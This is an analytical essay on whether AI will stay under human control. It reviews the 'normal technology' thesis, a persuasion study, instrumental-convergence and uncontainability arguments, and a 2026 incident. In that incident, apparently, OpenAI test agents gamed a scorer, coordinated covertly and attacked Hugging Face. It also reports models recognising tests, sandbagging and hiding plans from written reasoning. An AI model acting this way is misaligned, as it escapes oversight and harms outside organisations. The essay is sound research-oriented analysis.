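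Even if catastrophic misalignment is speculative in this sense, it isn't necessarily unlikely. Before astronomers had more measurements of the asteroid YR4, the chance that it would miss Earth was no reason to stop tracking it. Calling a risk an engineering problem is also little comfort if a product can go into use before anyone has solved that problem. Epic's sepsis tool passed internal validation and then failed in hospitals, even though no deception was involved.

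### Testing the prediction about persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions, that AI would not be able to meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think people are already close to the limit in both areas. The prediction about persuasion matters for control because the people who oversee an AI system are less effective if it can persuade them to drop their objections.

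Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how persuasive AI systems and several groups of people were. The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the experiments on political attitudes, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

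| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semifinalists in major competitions; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, coached | Two 4-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
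| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the policy positions themselves, and the best could win £1,000. After coaching, they used more words and made more factual claims, but their one-point improvement could have been due to chance. The AI's 4.1-point lead is over the coached debaters in their own experiment. Measured the same way, its lead before coaching was 6.0 points. No individual persuader's estimated effect was reliably larger than the AI's.

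The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. A debater's message averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut its factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

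In a separate experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

Many of these effects faded. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the political conversations, the AI's effect among the people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers offered people in the charity experiment another £1, they found no lasting effect of either the canvassers or the AI on donations.

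These results meet some of the prediction's conditions, since the debaters and canvassers were trained and the AI outperformed them by a meaningful amount. But changing one's mind about a policy isn't acting against one's self-interest. Giving away part of £1 is a small sacrifice, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to this sort of test when they discussed an earlier study in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity. They pointed out that people often donate voluntarily. The debaters also worked alone and could not paste in prepared text, whereas the prediction refers particularly to teams of people with simple tools.

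The prediction as written still holds, but the reasoning behind it looks weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that human slowness matters in chess but not in most other areas, yet it seems to have mattered a great deal in these conversations. The results with the slowed-down AI give them some support, since it had no obvious rhetorical skill that good debaters lacked. They also said it was unclear how much to allow for minor human limitations such as impatience. But if they allow for slow typing too, their prediction will hardly apply to real text conversations, in which nobody slows the AI down. As for control, an auditor who is paid to be suspicious may be harder to persuade than a survey participant, but this study didn't measure how much harder.

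### What would test the prediction about forecasting

Forecasters often measure their accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose that p is the best probability anyone could give with the information available, and q is the probability that a forecaster gives. The expected score is

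$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first term irreducible error because no amount of skill removes it. If the best possible forecast for an election is 70%, even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21. Somebody who says 60% can expect 0.22, only slightly worse. Narayanan and Kapoor bet that good teams of human forecasters are already about this close to the limit in geopolitics, so AI can improve on them only slightly.

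Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very rapidly, objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting accuracy, so it would be surprising if they had reached the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their claim wasn't about biology. In their view, forecasters do well because of training, data and tools, all of which can improve, including with AI's help. This is a fair reply, but it makes the prediction harder to test. If the human team may use the best AI system available, the system can beat the team only if the people make its forecasts worse.

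A good test would therefore specify in advance which tools the people could use, and include only geopolitical questions. It would also need many of them. If every question were like the election above, it would take more than 300 independent questions to distinguish the 60% forecaster from the perfect one with reasonable confidence. An AI system that won a short tournament might just have been lucky, and a narrow defeat wouldn't prove that people had reached the limit. This prediction needs its own evidence, because the persuasion study doesn't bear on it.

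### Adoption from 2024 to 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 guide gives other examples of slow adoption. The share of US doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models, which do more computation before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day.

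The last example later became less helpful to their case. GPT-5, released in August 2025, could switch to a thinking model automatically, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of such models then rose dramatically. At least some of the delay was due to an inconvenient menu, which a company can fix in one update, though reorganising a hospital takes longer.

The US economy was still fairly ordinary in 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson, who discusses the theory in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), agreed with its account of jobs. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of his evidence in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, US growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

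Software development has changed faster than most other work. Narayanan told the magazine Persuasion in 2026 that AI now writes most code, but the number of software engineers is still growing, perhaps slightly more slowly than before. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something a person will take responsibility for. AI has reduced the time spent writing code, and the other parts have expanded to fill it. Anthropic's rapidly growing revenue suggests that paid use is rising quickly, although revenue doesn't show how much customers have changed the way they work.

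Two years of data can't confirm a forecast about decades. If AI had already transformed most of the economy, that would have been evidence against the forecast, but it hasn't. Slow average adoption still gives only limited protection against losing control, because the risk depends more on the fastest adopters than on the average. If a system is dangerous, it may take only one careless organisation to connect it to something important.

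### Objections and replies

Staged adoption can't filter out a system that causes harm before anyone adopts it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal security evaluations, as Platformer notes, so no customer could try them on minor tasks first. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in their guide that benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. The attack is a counterexample, unless "deployed" includes giving a model tools inside the developer's lab.

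Their 2025 essay contains a partial reply. They considered that an agent might escape and copy itself, and said the main defences were better cybersecurity and stronger infrastructure outside the model. They also wanted developers to check for deception before release. They discussed the 2026 incidents in a September essay. Least privilege and monitoring can work in a laboratory as well as in a wholesaler's accounts department. But market pressure is weaker in a laboratory, because no customer is watching and the harm may fall on an outsider. In 2025 they approved of regulators who concentrated on how people use AI rather than on how companies develop it, but the attack is a reason to regulate some of the development too.

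Thompson's objection concerns the misuse of AI. He accepts the forecast about jobs but thinks AI is abnormal in another way, because new dangers can emerge that even its developers didn't expect. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures. They argue instead that society can strengthen its defences and that defenders can use AI too. Safety from misuse then depends on whether people build those defences, and slow economic change is no evidence that they will.

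Alexander also asks what would happen if AI systems started to improve themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better technical design wouldn't remove obstacles outside the system, such as the need for permissions, experiments and changes in organisations. They add in a footnote that their whole theory might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement happens. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) similarly told a conference in July that the framework is right "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through self-improvement. That exception covers most of what worries people who expect such a discontinuity soon.

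*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as foreseeing a future in which chief executives might leave most of their big decisions to AI, and asks what is normal about that. Narayanan's emphasis on human accountability partly answers this, since a company can still require a named person to take responsibility. But an executive who can't judge the AI's advice is in the same position as the clerk with 200 invoices to approve. Narayanan and Kapoor rejected that arrangement because the person becomes a rubber stamp, and it is no safer for bigger decisions.

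## Arguments that more capable systems would escape human control

The wholesaler's clerk can stop a bad payment because she can recognise one and the agent can't change its own limits. People who think advanced AI can't be controlled expect both advantages to shrink as systems become more capable. Some argue from the goals a trained system would pursue, others from how little its overseers would understand, and a few from a mathematical proof.

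### What a trained system would pursue

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument from goals in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom expanded it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, drew the bleakest conclusion from it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

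1. Companies will build AI systems that pursue goals over long periods and are better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion.
2. Training doesn't reliably fix which goals such a system pursues.
3. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and to prevent people from switching it off.
4. A system with those reasons and abilities would overcome human resistance.
5. So people would lose control of it.

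The second premise comes from developers' reliance on rewards to shape what a model does. Sometimes the reward is wrong. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, describe a game-playing agent whose developers want it to finish the game but reward it for points, so it learns a trick that earns points without finishing. A subtler failure is possible even with a perfect reward, because two different goals can produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in situations that training didn't include. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sweeteners that contain no energy. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, summarises Bostrom's related point that there is no special reason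 to expect a superintelligence to share human values, since its intelligence would have a different origin from ours.

The third premise is known as instrumental convergence. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) defines instrumental goals as unprogrammed goals that help a system reach the goals its makers programmed. "Convergence" means that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals.

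Suppose an AI system has a long calculation to finish, and there is a 5% chance that its operators will switch it off first. It could disable the switch, but the attempt has a 1% chance of ruining the calculation. Disabling the switch would raise its chance of finishing from 95% to 99%. It improves its odds this way whenever the attempt is less likely to ruin the calculation than the operators are to switch it off. The same reasoning applies if the task is curing a disease or making paperclips, and it doesn't require the system to fear death.

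The precautions that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would make it harder for an AI system to tamper with its off switch. If the switch is well guarded, tampering isn't worth trying for a system whose only aim is to finish its task. Greater skill at hacking would make tampering easier again, so much of the disagreement is about whether safeguards or hacking skills would improve faster.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites a more general result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proved that optimal strategies tend to acquire and keep power in environments with certain symmetries. The result has limited application to real models, because a trained network does well on its training tasks but may be far from optimal elsewhere.

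A serious weakness of the argument is its claim about "most goals". The claim may be true of most goals a system could conceivably have, but developers don't pick goals at random. They train models to be useful and obedient, mostly on tasks that end. An agent that only has to pay today's invoices by five o'clock would gain little from acquiring more computing power.

Defenders of the argument answer that customers want agents that can work for weeks and keep going when something breaks. An agent that has learned to get round a broken tool may also get round a missing permission, since both are obstacles to finishing the job. This reply is convincing about small acts of overreach. Fourie treats a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a model invented identities to get malicious code approved, as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals in an existing system. The reply is less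 convincing about an attempt to seize world power, which would require goals that are open-ended and stable over time, and nobody knows whether ordinary training produces such goals.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* points out that large corporations also have abilities far beyond any individual's, pursue goals that only partly match the public's, and seek power. They cause plenty of trouble, but people haven't lost control of the world to them, so the argument that we would lose control to AI may prove too much. One difference is that corporations are made of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign. A regulator can also usually understand what a firm is doing once she has its files. An AI system that didn't need human staff would lack these checks. The comparison is therefore more reassuring about today's agents, which depend on a company's staff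 and computers, than about a system that could operate independently.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a Stanford course on AI's social and economic impact, argues in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that computers have no intentions beyond their instructions. He says a superintelligence would probably just wait for input. He cites the Hugging Face break-in, after which OpenAI's software finished its assigned task and reported its results instead of starting a project of its own.

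Kaplan is right that this incident gives no sign of independent ambitions, but instrumental convergence doesn't require them. By his own account, OpenAI had told the software to pursue advanced exploitation, and the software came up with breaking into another company as a way to do that. He also says that if a self-improving system failed to carry out its owner's intentions, that would be a "bug". People who fear loss of control could accept that word, but they think such a bug would be unusually hard to fix because the faulty system would have a reason to prevent the repair.

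The fourth premise concerns only hypothetical systems. As far as anyone knows, no existing system could defeat a government determined to shut it down. Bostrom himself thought the danger was a reason for governments to act early. Goertzel (2015) reports Bostrom's view that governments should heavily regulate advanced AI development and perhaps restrict it to a small group of approved researchers, in a critical essay that shares the title of Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence*.

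### Judging work that nobody can follow

A supervisor can only correct a mistake she notices. To notice it, she has to follow the reasoning behind the work or judge the result independently. If an AI system became so capable that people could do neither, they could no longer correct its mistakes, even if the system was trying to help.

Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, calls the missing condition *cognitive comparability*, a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. He imagines a superintelligence that governments give a limited public role, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. Human institutions can legally suspend or replace it, and it is trying to do its job, so his argument doesn't depend on the system having bad goals.

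Rost compares this arrangement with a central bank. Politicians can hold a central bank to account by demanding that it publish its reasoning, questioning its officials and replacing its leaders. These checks work fairly independently. If the published minutes are obscure, a legislature with a few good economists on its staff can still see that inflation is too high and appoint somebody else. With a superintelligence, Rost argues, all of the checks would depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate the system for themselves. If they lack that ability, the explanations won't help them, and they won't know which questions to ask or when to replace the system.

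Three checks that each miss one error in ten will all miss the same error about once in a thousand if their failures are independent. If they always miss the same errors, together they will still miss one in ten, and adding a fourth check of the same kind won't help.

Rost also separates opacity from incomprehensibility. An opaque system is one whose reasoning people can't see, perhaps because they lack the tools or because somebody is hiding it. COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque because its developer claimed its workings were a trade secret, although the underlying statistics are simple. An incomprehensible system is one whose reasoning people couldn't follow even with full access. Better tools can reduce opacity, but they wouldn't increase people's capacity to understand.

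Current AI models are at least partly opaque. Researchers can identify some of the features inside a large model but generally can't fully explain a particular decision. They can only guess whether a future system would be incomprehensible, and Rost accepts that his assessment would change substantially if the problem turned out to be mere opacity.

### Tests and written reasoning as evidence

The two main substitutes for looking inside a model are testing its behaviour and reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Findings from 2025 and 2026 give overseers less reason to rely on either.

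Developers and outside evaluators have found that frontier models can often recognise when they are being tested, and that some behave better when they do. Car regulators had a similar problem when Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test ended. Researchers discovered this by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers programmed the cars to do this, but a model can learn to recognise tests without being programmed to, from clues a person would also use, such as an implausibly convenient opportunity to misbehave. A pass on a safety test is therefore harder to interpret than a failure, because the model might behave differently when those clues are missing. Fourie also mentions "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test of dangerous skills, though he calls the evidence for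 it anecdotal.

Kaplan takes a much more favourable view of the reasoning that models write out. He argues in Persuasion that computers have become more transparent than ever, because anyone who clicks on a chatbot's "thinking" display can inspect its internal deliberations. The display has helped investigators work out why agents misbehaved, but it is text that the model generates, and it can differ from the computation that produces the answer. Researchers have tested this by slipping a hint into a question and looking for cases where the hint changed the model's answer but the written reasoning never mentioned it. Such cases are common. Training can make the problem worse. If a developer penalises a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing down the plan. By 2026, written reasoning had become a less reliable guide than it had seemed when such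 models first appeared.

These findings concern systems that people use now. Operators can still withhold access, log actions and switch the computers off, so the findings don't show that current models are beyond control. But they mean that the evidence people would most naturally use to decide whether to give a system more access is getting weaker, just as companies are expanding that access.

### Judging the results instead

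The strongest objection to the argument from unequal ability is that overseers could judge an AI system by its track record, as people often do with experts they can't follow. A patient who doesn't understand the biochemistry of a drug can tell whether the pain has gone, and a chess player who can't explain an engine's move can still see who won. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it. For example, a small program can check a formal mathematical proof that no living person could have discovered.

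Rost replies that a track record is useful only if people can work out what would have happened without the system. A capable enough system that helped run an economy would change the conditions by which people judged it, and might be able to predict and influence the measurements. He thinks the system might be the only one able to tell whether those measurements still reflected what people cared about.

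The reply works for economic policy, where nobody can rerun the year with a different adviser, but it is weak where people can check the result, as with a mathematical proof, a bridge that engineers can load-test, or a payment to a known supplier. Rost's own suggestion for future proposals is to limit such a system to areas where people can assess the outcomes, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Competition might push companies and governments beyond those areas, but that would be a result of their behavior, not of the system's capabilities.

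Rost also considers whether his premises guarantee the result. He takes his criteria from democratic theory and applies them to an entity that he has defined as exceeding human understanding, so the entity's failure is unsurprising. He answers that the same criteria give mixed results for real institutions. Central banks mostly satisfy accountability, for instance, while emergency powers strain the requirement that people can reverse them. This shows that the criteria can distinguish between cases, but the verdict on superintelligence still depends on the stipulation that nobody could follow its reasoning. The argument establishes what would happen if the gap in understanding became that large, but isn't evidence that it will.

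An overseer who notices a mistake must still be able to correct it. Soares and other researchers call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates when people correct it or switch it off, despite having incentives to resist. Rost sees three obvious ways to get a corrigible superintelligence, and none is satisfactory. Its goals could include accepting correction, but then someone must already have solved the problem of giving it the right goals. Its design could make resistance impossible however clever it became, but nobody has demonstrated such a design. Or it could be too weak to resist, but then it wouldn't be a superintelligence. He leaves open a fourth possibility, that a system might conclude for itself that keeping people's trust was worth the constraint, but a safety inspector could hardly rely on that.

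### A proof that no program can always detect harm

The third argument starts from a theorem, to avoid guesses about future systems. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no program can always determine whether another program will harm people. It builds on the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed in the 1930s to be unsolvable.

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Suppose a program called Halt could always do this correctly, in finite time, for any program and input. Someone could then write a second program, Contrary, that takes the text of a program and uses Halt to find out whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. Contrary then runs forever if the answer is "finishes" and stops if the answer is "runs forever".

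Contrary can take its own text as input. If Halt's output is that Contrary will finish, Contrary runs forever. If the output is that Contrary will run forever, it stops. Halt is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect harm detector would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose that Harm(R, D) always works out, in finite time and without hurting anyone, whether running program R on input D would harm people.
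2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then runs a routine that harms people.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if T finishes. So HaltHarm harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise does not.
4. Without running HaltHarm, ask Harm about it. If Harm answers "harmful", T halts. If Harm answers "harmless", T runs forever.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible. So Harm can't exist.

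The proof is correct, and it is short because Turing had already proved the difficult part. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, since its task and the state of the world are arbitrarily complex, and that its programming language must include at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that containing it is "incomputable".

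The second assumption is that the harmful operation is available to the program and that nothing blocks it. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power applies here, because a system that can simulate any program still can't empty a bank account it has no access to.

### What the proof leaves open

Alfonseca and colleagues call a system containable if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. The theorem rules out a checker that judges every program correctly, but it allows one that approves only the programs it can prove harmless and blocks all the others, including many that would have been fine. Such a checker never lets a harmful program through, provided that its definition of harm is right. Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, has a checker of this kind for small programs that users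 add to its core. It refuses any program that it can't show will finish, and programmers put up with rewriting the harmless ones it rejects.

The theorem also applies to ordinary software, so if it alone made a superintelligence uncontrollable, it would make a word processor uncontrollable too. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear war, yet people still open apps. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that the halting problem covers the familiar case of a program that freezes, and that its unsolvability doesn't prevent an algorithm from giving the right answer for some programs.

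Alfonseca and colleagues give another example of the difference between a general method and a particular case. A "busy beaver" is the program of a given size that prints the most symbols on a blank tape before it stops. No general method can identify the busy beavers of every size. When they wrote, mathematicians hadn't identified the busy beaver even for machines with five internal states, because about 40 candidates seemed to run forever but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024, an online collaboration resolved the remaining machines and proved that the long-standing champion, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, was the winner. The six-state case is far harder. Undecidability doesn't rule out solving one case after another, but the effort can grow extremely fast.

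Melo and colleagues base their reply to the impossibility argument on this difference. They agree that no program can verify an *arbitrary* AI system, but developers don't have to start with one. They can start with components they have proved safe, combine them only in ways that preserve the proof, and require every computation to stop after a finite number of steps. A standard neural network already does a fixed amount of work for each output. If its input is L bits long, somebody could in principle check all 2^L possible inputs. In practice this is infeasible for anything interesting, because even a 125-character message contains 1,000 bits, which allows about 10^301 possibilities.

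Melo and colleagues therefore suggest adding a separate judging program that examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system then always satisfies the judge, whatever the network inside it does. But somebody has to write a judge that recognises harm, which they acknowledge is the main difficulty. Checking that a probability lies between 0 and 1 is easy, but it is much harder to tell whether a paragraph of legal advice or a change to a power station's software will later hurt somebody.

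In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that safety verification fails for systems that modify themselves. He accepts that people can sometimes verify a fixed system at one moment, but argues that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying program, whether a safe version will rewrite itself into an unsafe one. He argues that a second AI system can't solve this by supervising the first, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI and need a supervisor. He concludes that certification can last only if the system has stopped changing its behaviour.

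This conclusion seems too strong for systems that people design with certification in mind. If a program may rewrite everything except a fixed filter on its outputs, its behaviour can keep changing, but its outputs will always pass the filter. If the program instead has to supply a formal proof of safety with each proposed change, the supervisor only has to check the proofs, which a small and simple program can do. Gumbau Mezquita discusses shields and proofs of this kind and reasonably calls them sacrifices, since they give up some generality, speed or exactness. The system would have to forgo some safe improvements because it couldn't prove they were safe. But such sacrifices don't make control impossible, and engineers accept them in aircraft and railway signalling.

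Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this. They say that formal verification works only for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that people want superintelligence for problems that don't fit the restrictions, such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may well be right, but then the obstacle is that people would find verifiable systems less useful, and a government could in principle decide to accept that.

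### Yampolskiy's broader claim

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has defended a broader position for over a decade. Alfonseca and colleagues quote his 2012 advice that nobody should ever let an AI out of confinement. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that even confinement is unlikely to work and that powerful AI systems are "uncontainable". He also describes limits on people's ability to predict, explain and verify what advanced AI does, and concludes that nobody can fully control it.

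Yampolskiy notes that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues covers only arbitrary programs, so he doesn't rest his case on it. His evidence about confinement is mostly the judgement of researchers who have studied it. His claim that advanced AI can't be fully controlled is therefore broader than the theorem but less certain, because a collection of difficulties, some proved and some only probable, is not a proof. The claim also depends on the word "fully", since people don't fully control horses, rivers or large companies, but live with them by limiting the damage. Yampolskiy's strongest argument is that a single failure might be too many if the system is powerful enough.

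*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* similarly argues that sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. It bases this on Turing's work and on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent mathematical system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor refute. But unpredictable behaviour can still be confined, as when a lottery machine draws an unpredictable number from a known set of balls.

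### What "uncontrollable in practice" would require

The theorem alone doesn't show that people couldn't control an AI system. Anyone arguing that would also have to show that companies will build systems that no checker can certify and give them dangerous access, that harmful actions will get past imperfect checks often enough to matter, that people can't contain or reverse the results in time, and that nobody will stop the system from running in the first place. Companies already build systems without such certification, since nobody has a formal guarantee for any frontier model's behaviour in general use.

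Alfonseca and colleagues say that the error rate can at best be made as small as one likes, but never zero. Suppose an AI system proposes a million actions a day, one in 10,000 of them is harmful, and a checker catches 99.9% of the harmful ones. Then about one harmful action gets through every ten days. That rate is tolerable if the action is a £4,000 payment that the bank can cancel, but not if it could be the release of a pathogen.

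The calculation also treats harmful actions as accidents. A system with its own goal might look for the kinds of action that the checker tends to miss, and then its failures wouldn't be spread evenly over ten-day intervals. The impossibility argument is therefore very frightening only if it is combined with the argument from goals and some reason to think that people would respond too slowly.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, questions how fast AI could cause a catastrophe. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, argues that a rapid catastrophe would require several conditions to hold. A superintelligent system must exist, have the necessary knowledge or acquire it quickly, and use it to gain control of something dangerous. It must also have enough knowledge and control to cause a catastrophe, and misuse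 them within days or weeks. He thinks acquiring knowledge is often the slow part, because new weapons or materials require physical experiments and intelligence can't make cells grow faster.

He models discovery as a search through possible ideas, of which a fraction r are productive. A system's intelligence β is the probability that it picks the best available idea. Otherwise it picks at random. The more intelligent system, H, then finds its next productive idea faster than the less intelligent one, L, by a factor of

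$$M = \frac{\beta_H + (1-\beta_H)\,r}{\beta_L + (1-\beta_L)\,r}$$

If one system has an intelligence score (β) of 0.9 and the other 0.1, and a tenth of the ideas are productive, the smarter system is 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8, times as fast. However rare productive ideas become, its advantage can't exceed 9, the ratio of the two scores. In Luuk's simulations, even a system that always chose the best available idea took 902 units of time when experiments were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were quick. Requiring authorisation at a few points cut the smarter system's advantage from 8.6 to 2.8 in a purely digital setting.

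The ceiling follows from Luuk's assumptions that intelligence affects only the choice of idea and that every experiment of a given kind takes the same time, whoever designs it. A very capable system might design one experiment that replaced twenty, or find an existing result that made the experiment unnecessary. The simulations illustrate his assumptions well but don't test them. He also acknowledges that the ceiling offers less protection in purely digital areas such as hacking, where a system can try thousands of ideas in an afternoon. A slower loss of control gives people extra time, but they would still lose control unless they noticed what was happening and used that time.

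Kaplan doubts that superintelligence is a coherent prospect. He argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, and that self-improvement always runs into limits. He gives the example of speeding up a web browser from ten seconds to one second and then to a tenth of a second. However fast it gets, it can never fetch a page before the user asks for it. Both points have some merit, but the arguments about control depend only on particular abilities, such as hacking or persuasion, which people can measure without agreeing on a definition of intelligence. The browser also became a hundred times as fast before it neared its limit, and an AI system could likewise far exceed human ability before reaching its own.

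### How much experts disagree

Expert opinion on loss of control ranges from near certainty to dismissal. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine" alongside the dominance and extinction doctrines. Its supporters expect AI to take over some or most human work, perhaps with severe effects on jobs and political power, but don't expect it to cause human extinction or overturn the existing economic and military order. Many experts give some weight to all three doctrines. Andrea Miotti, one of the paper's four authors, campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, so the paper doesn't come from neutral observers, but its classification is useful whether or not one supports the ban.

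People who expect loss of control describe different scenarios. Amadori and colleagues mention a sudden takeover by a single system that had seemed cooperative, and a gradual process in which AI systems replace people throughout the economy, politics and society until people no longer decide anything important. The gradual process could happen without deception or broken security. It resembles Rost's worry that legislatures would keep handing over responsibilities, each time for good reasons, because the AI system did the job better.

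The largest survey of AI researchers, conducted by AI Impacts in 2023, collected answers from 2,778 people. According to Rost, their median estimate was that machines would have an even chance of matching or surpassing people at every task by 2047. Respondents also gave a median 10% chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A different group of respondents, asked about the same outcome from AI advances of any kind, gave a median of 5%. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because it includes the cases where people can't control AI. The researchers evidently didn't have precise estimates in mind, and their answers depended on how the question drew their attention to the danger.

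The survey also predates agents that could work for hours unsupervised and the findings about test recognition. Researchers who write machine-learning papers aren't necessarily experts on control, and those with strong feelings may have been more likely to reply. The figures are therefore poor estimates of the risk, but better evidence that many people in the field took loss of control seriously, even though the typical respondent thought it unlikely.

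## What the loss-of-control incidents of 2026 show

Until 2026, people debating loss of control of AI relied mostly on theory, laboratory tests and surveys of experts. Then AI companies began to report that agents they were testing had got into other organisations' computers. The best documented of these incidents is the attack on Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face, three outside researchers and OpenAI, which ran the agents, have all published accounts of it.

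### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to see how well its models could attack software. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from helping with hacking. It relied instead on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to keep the agents from reaching the internet or each other.

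According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company offers to customers, and a research model that it never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

Some of ExploitGym's tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

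OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were not supposed to communicate with each other. On 8 July, an agent that was stuck left a request for help where other agents could read it, and they replied. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two non-profits that study dangerous behaviour in AI models.

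The agents appeared to be trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and acted as though an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool that scorer, and Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags on the first evening.

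This account of the agents' motives relies heavily on their written reasoning, which is an imperfect guide. But their behaviour fits the account, since they kept going after they had the flags.

The written reasoning also shows that agents had information about the limits of their task and exceeded them. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then went back to looking for a solution. Another hesitated over running code on Hugging Face's systems, and a different agent posted "GO" and gave it six minutes. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

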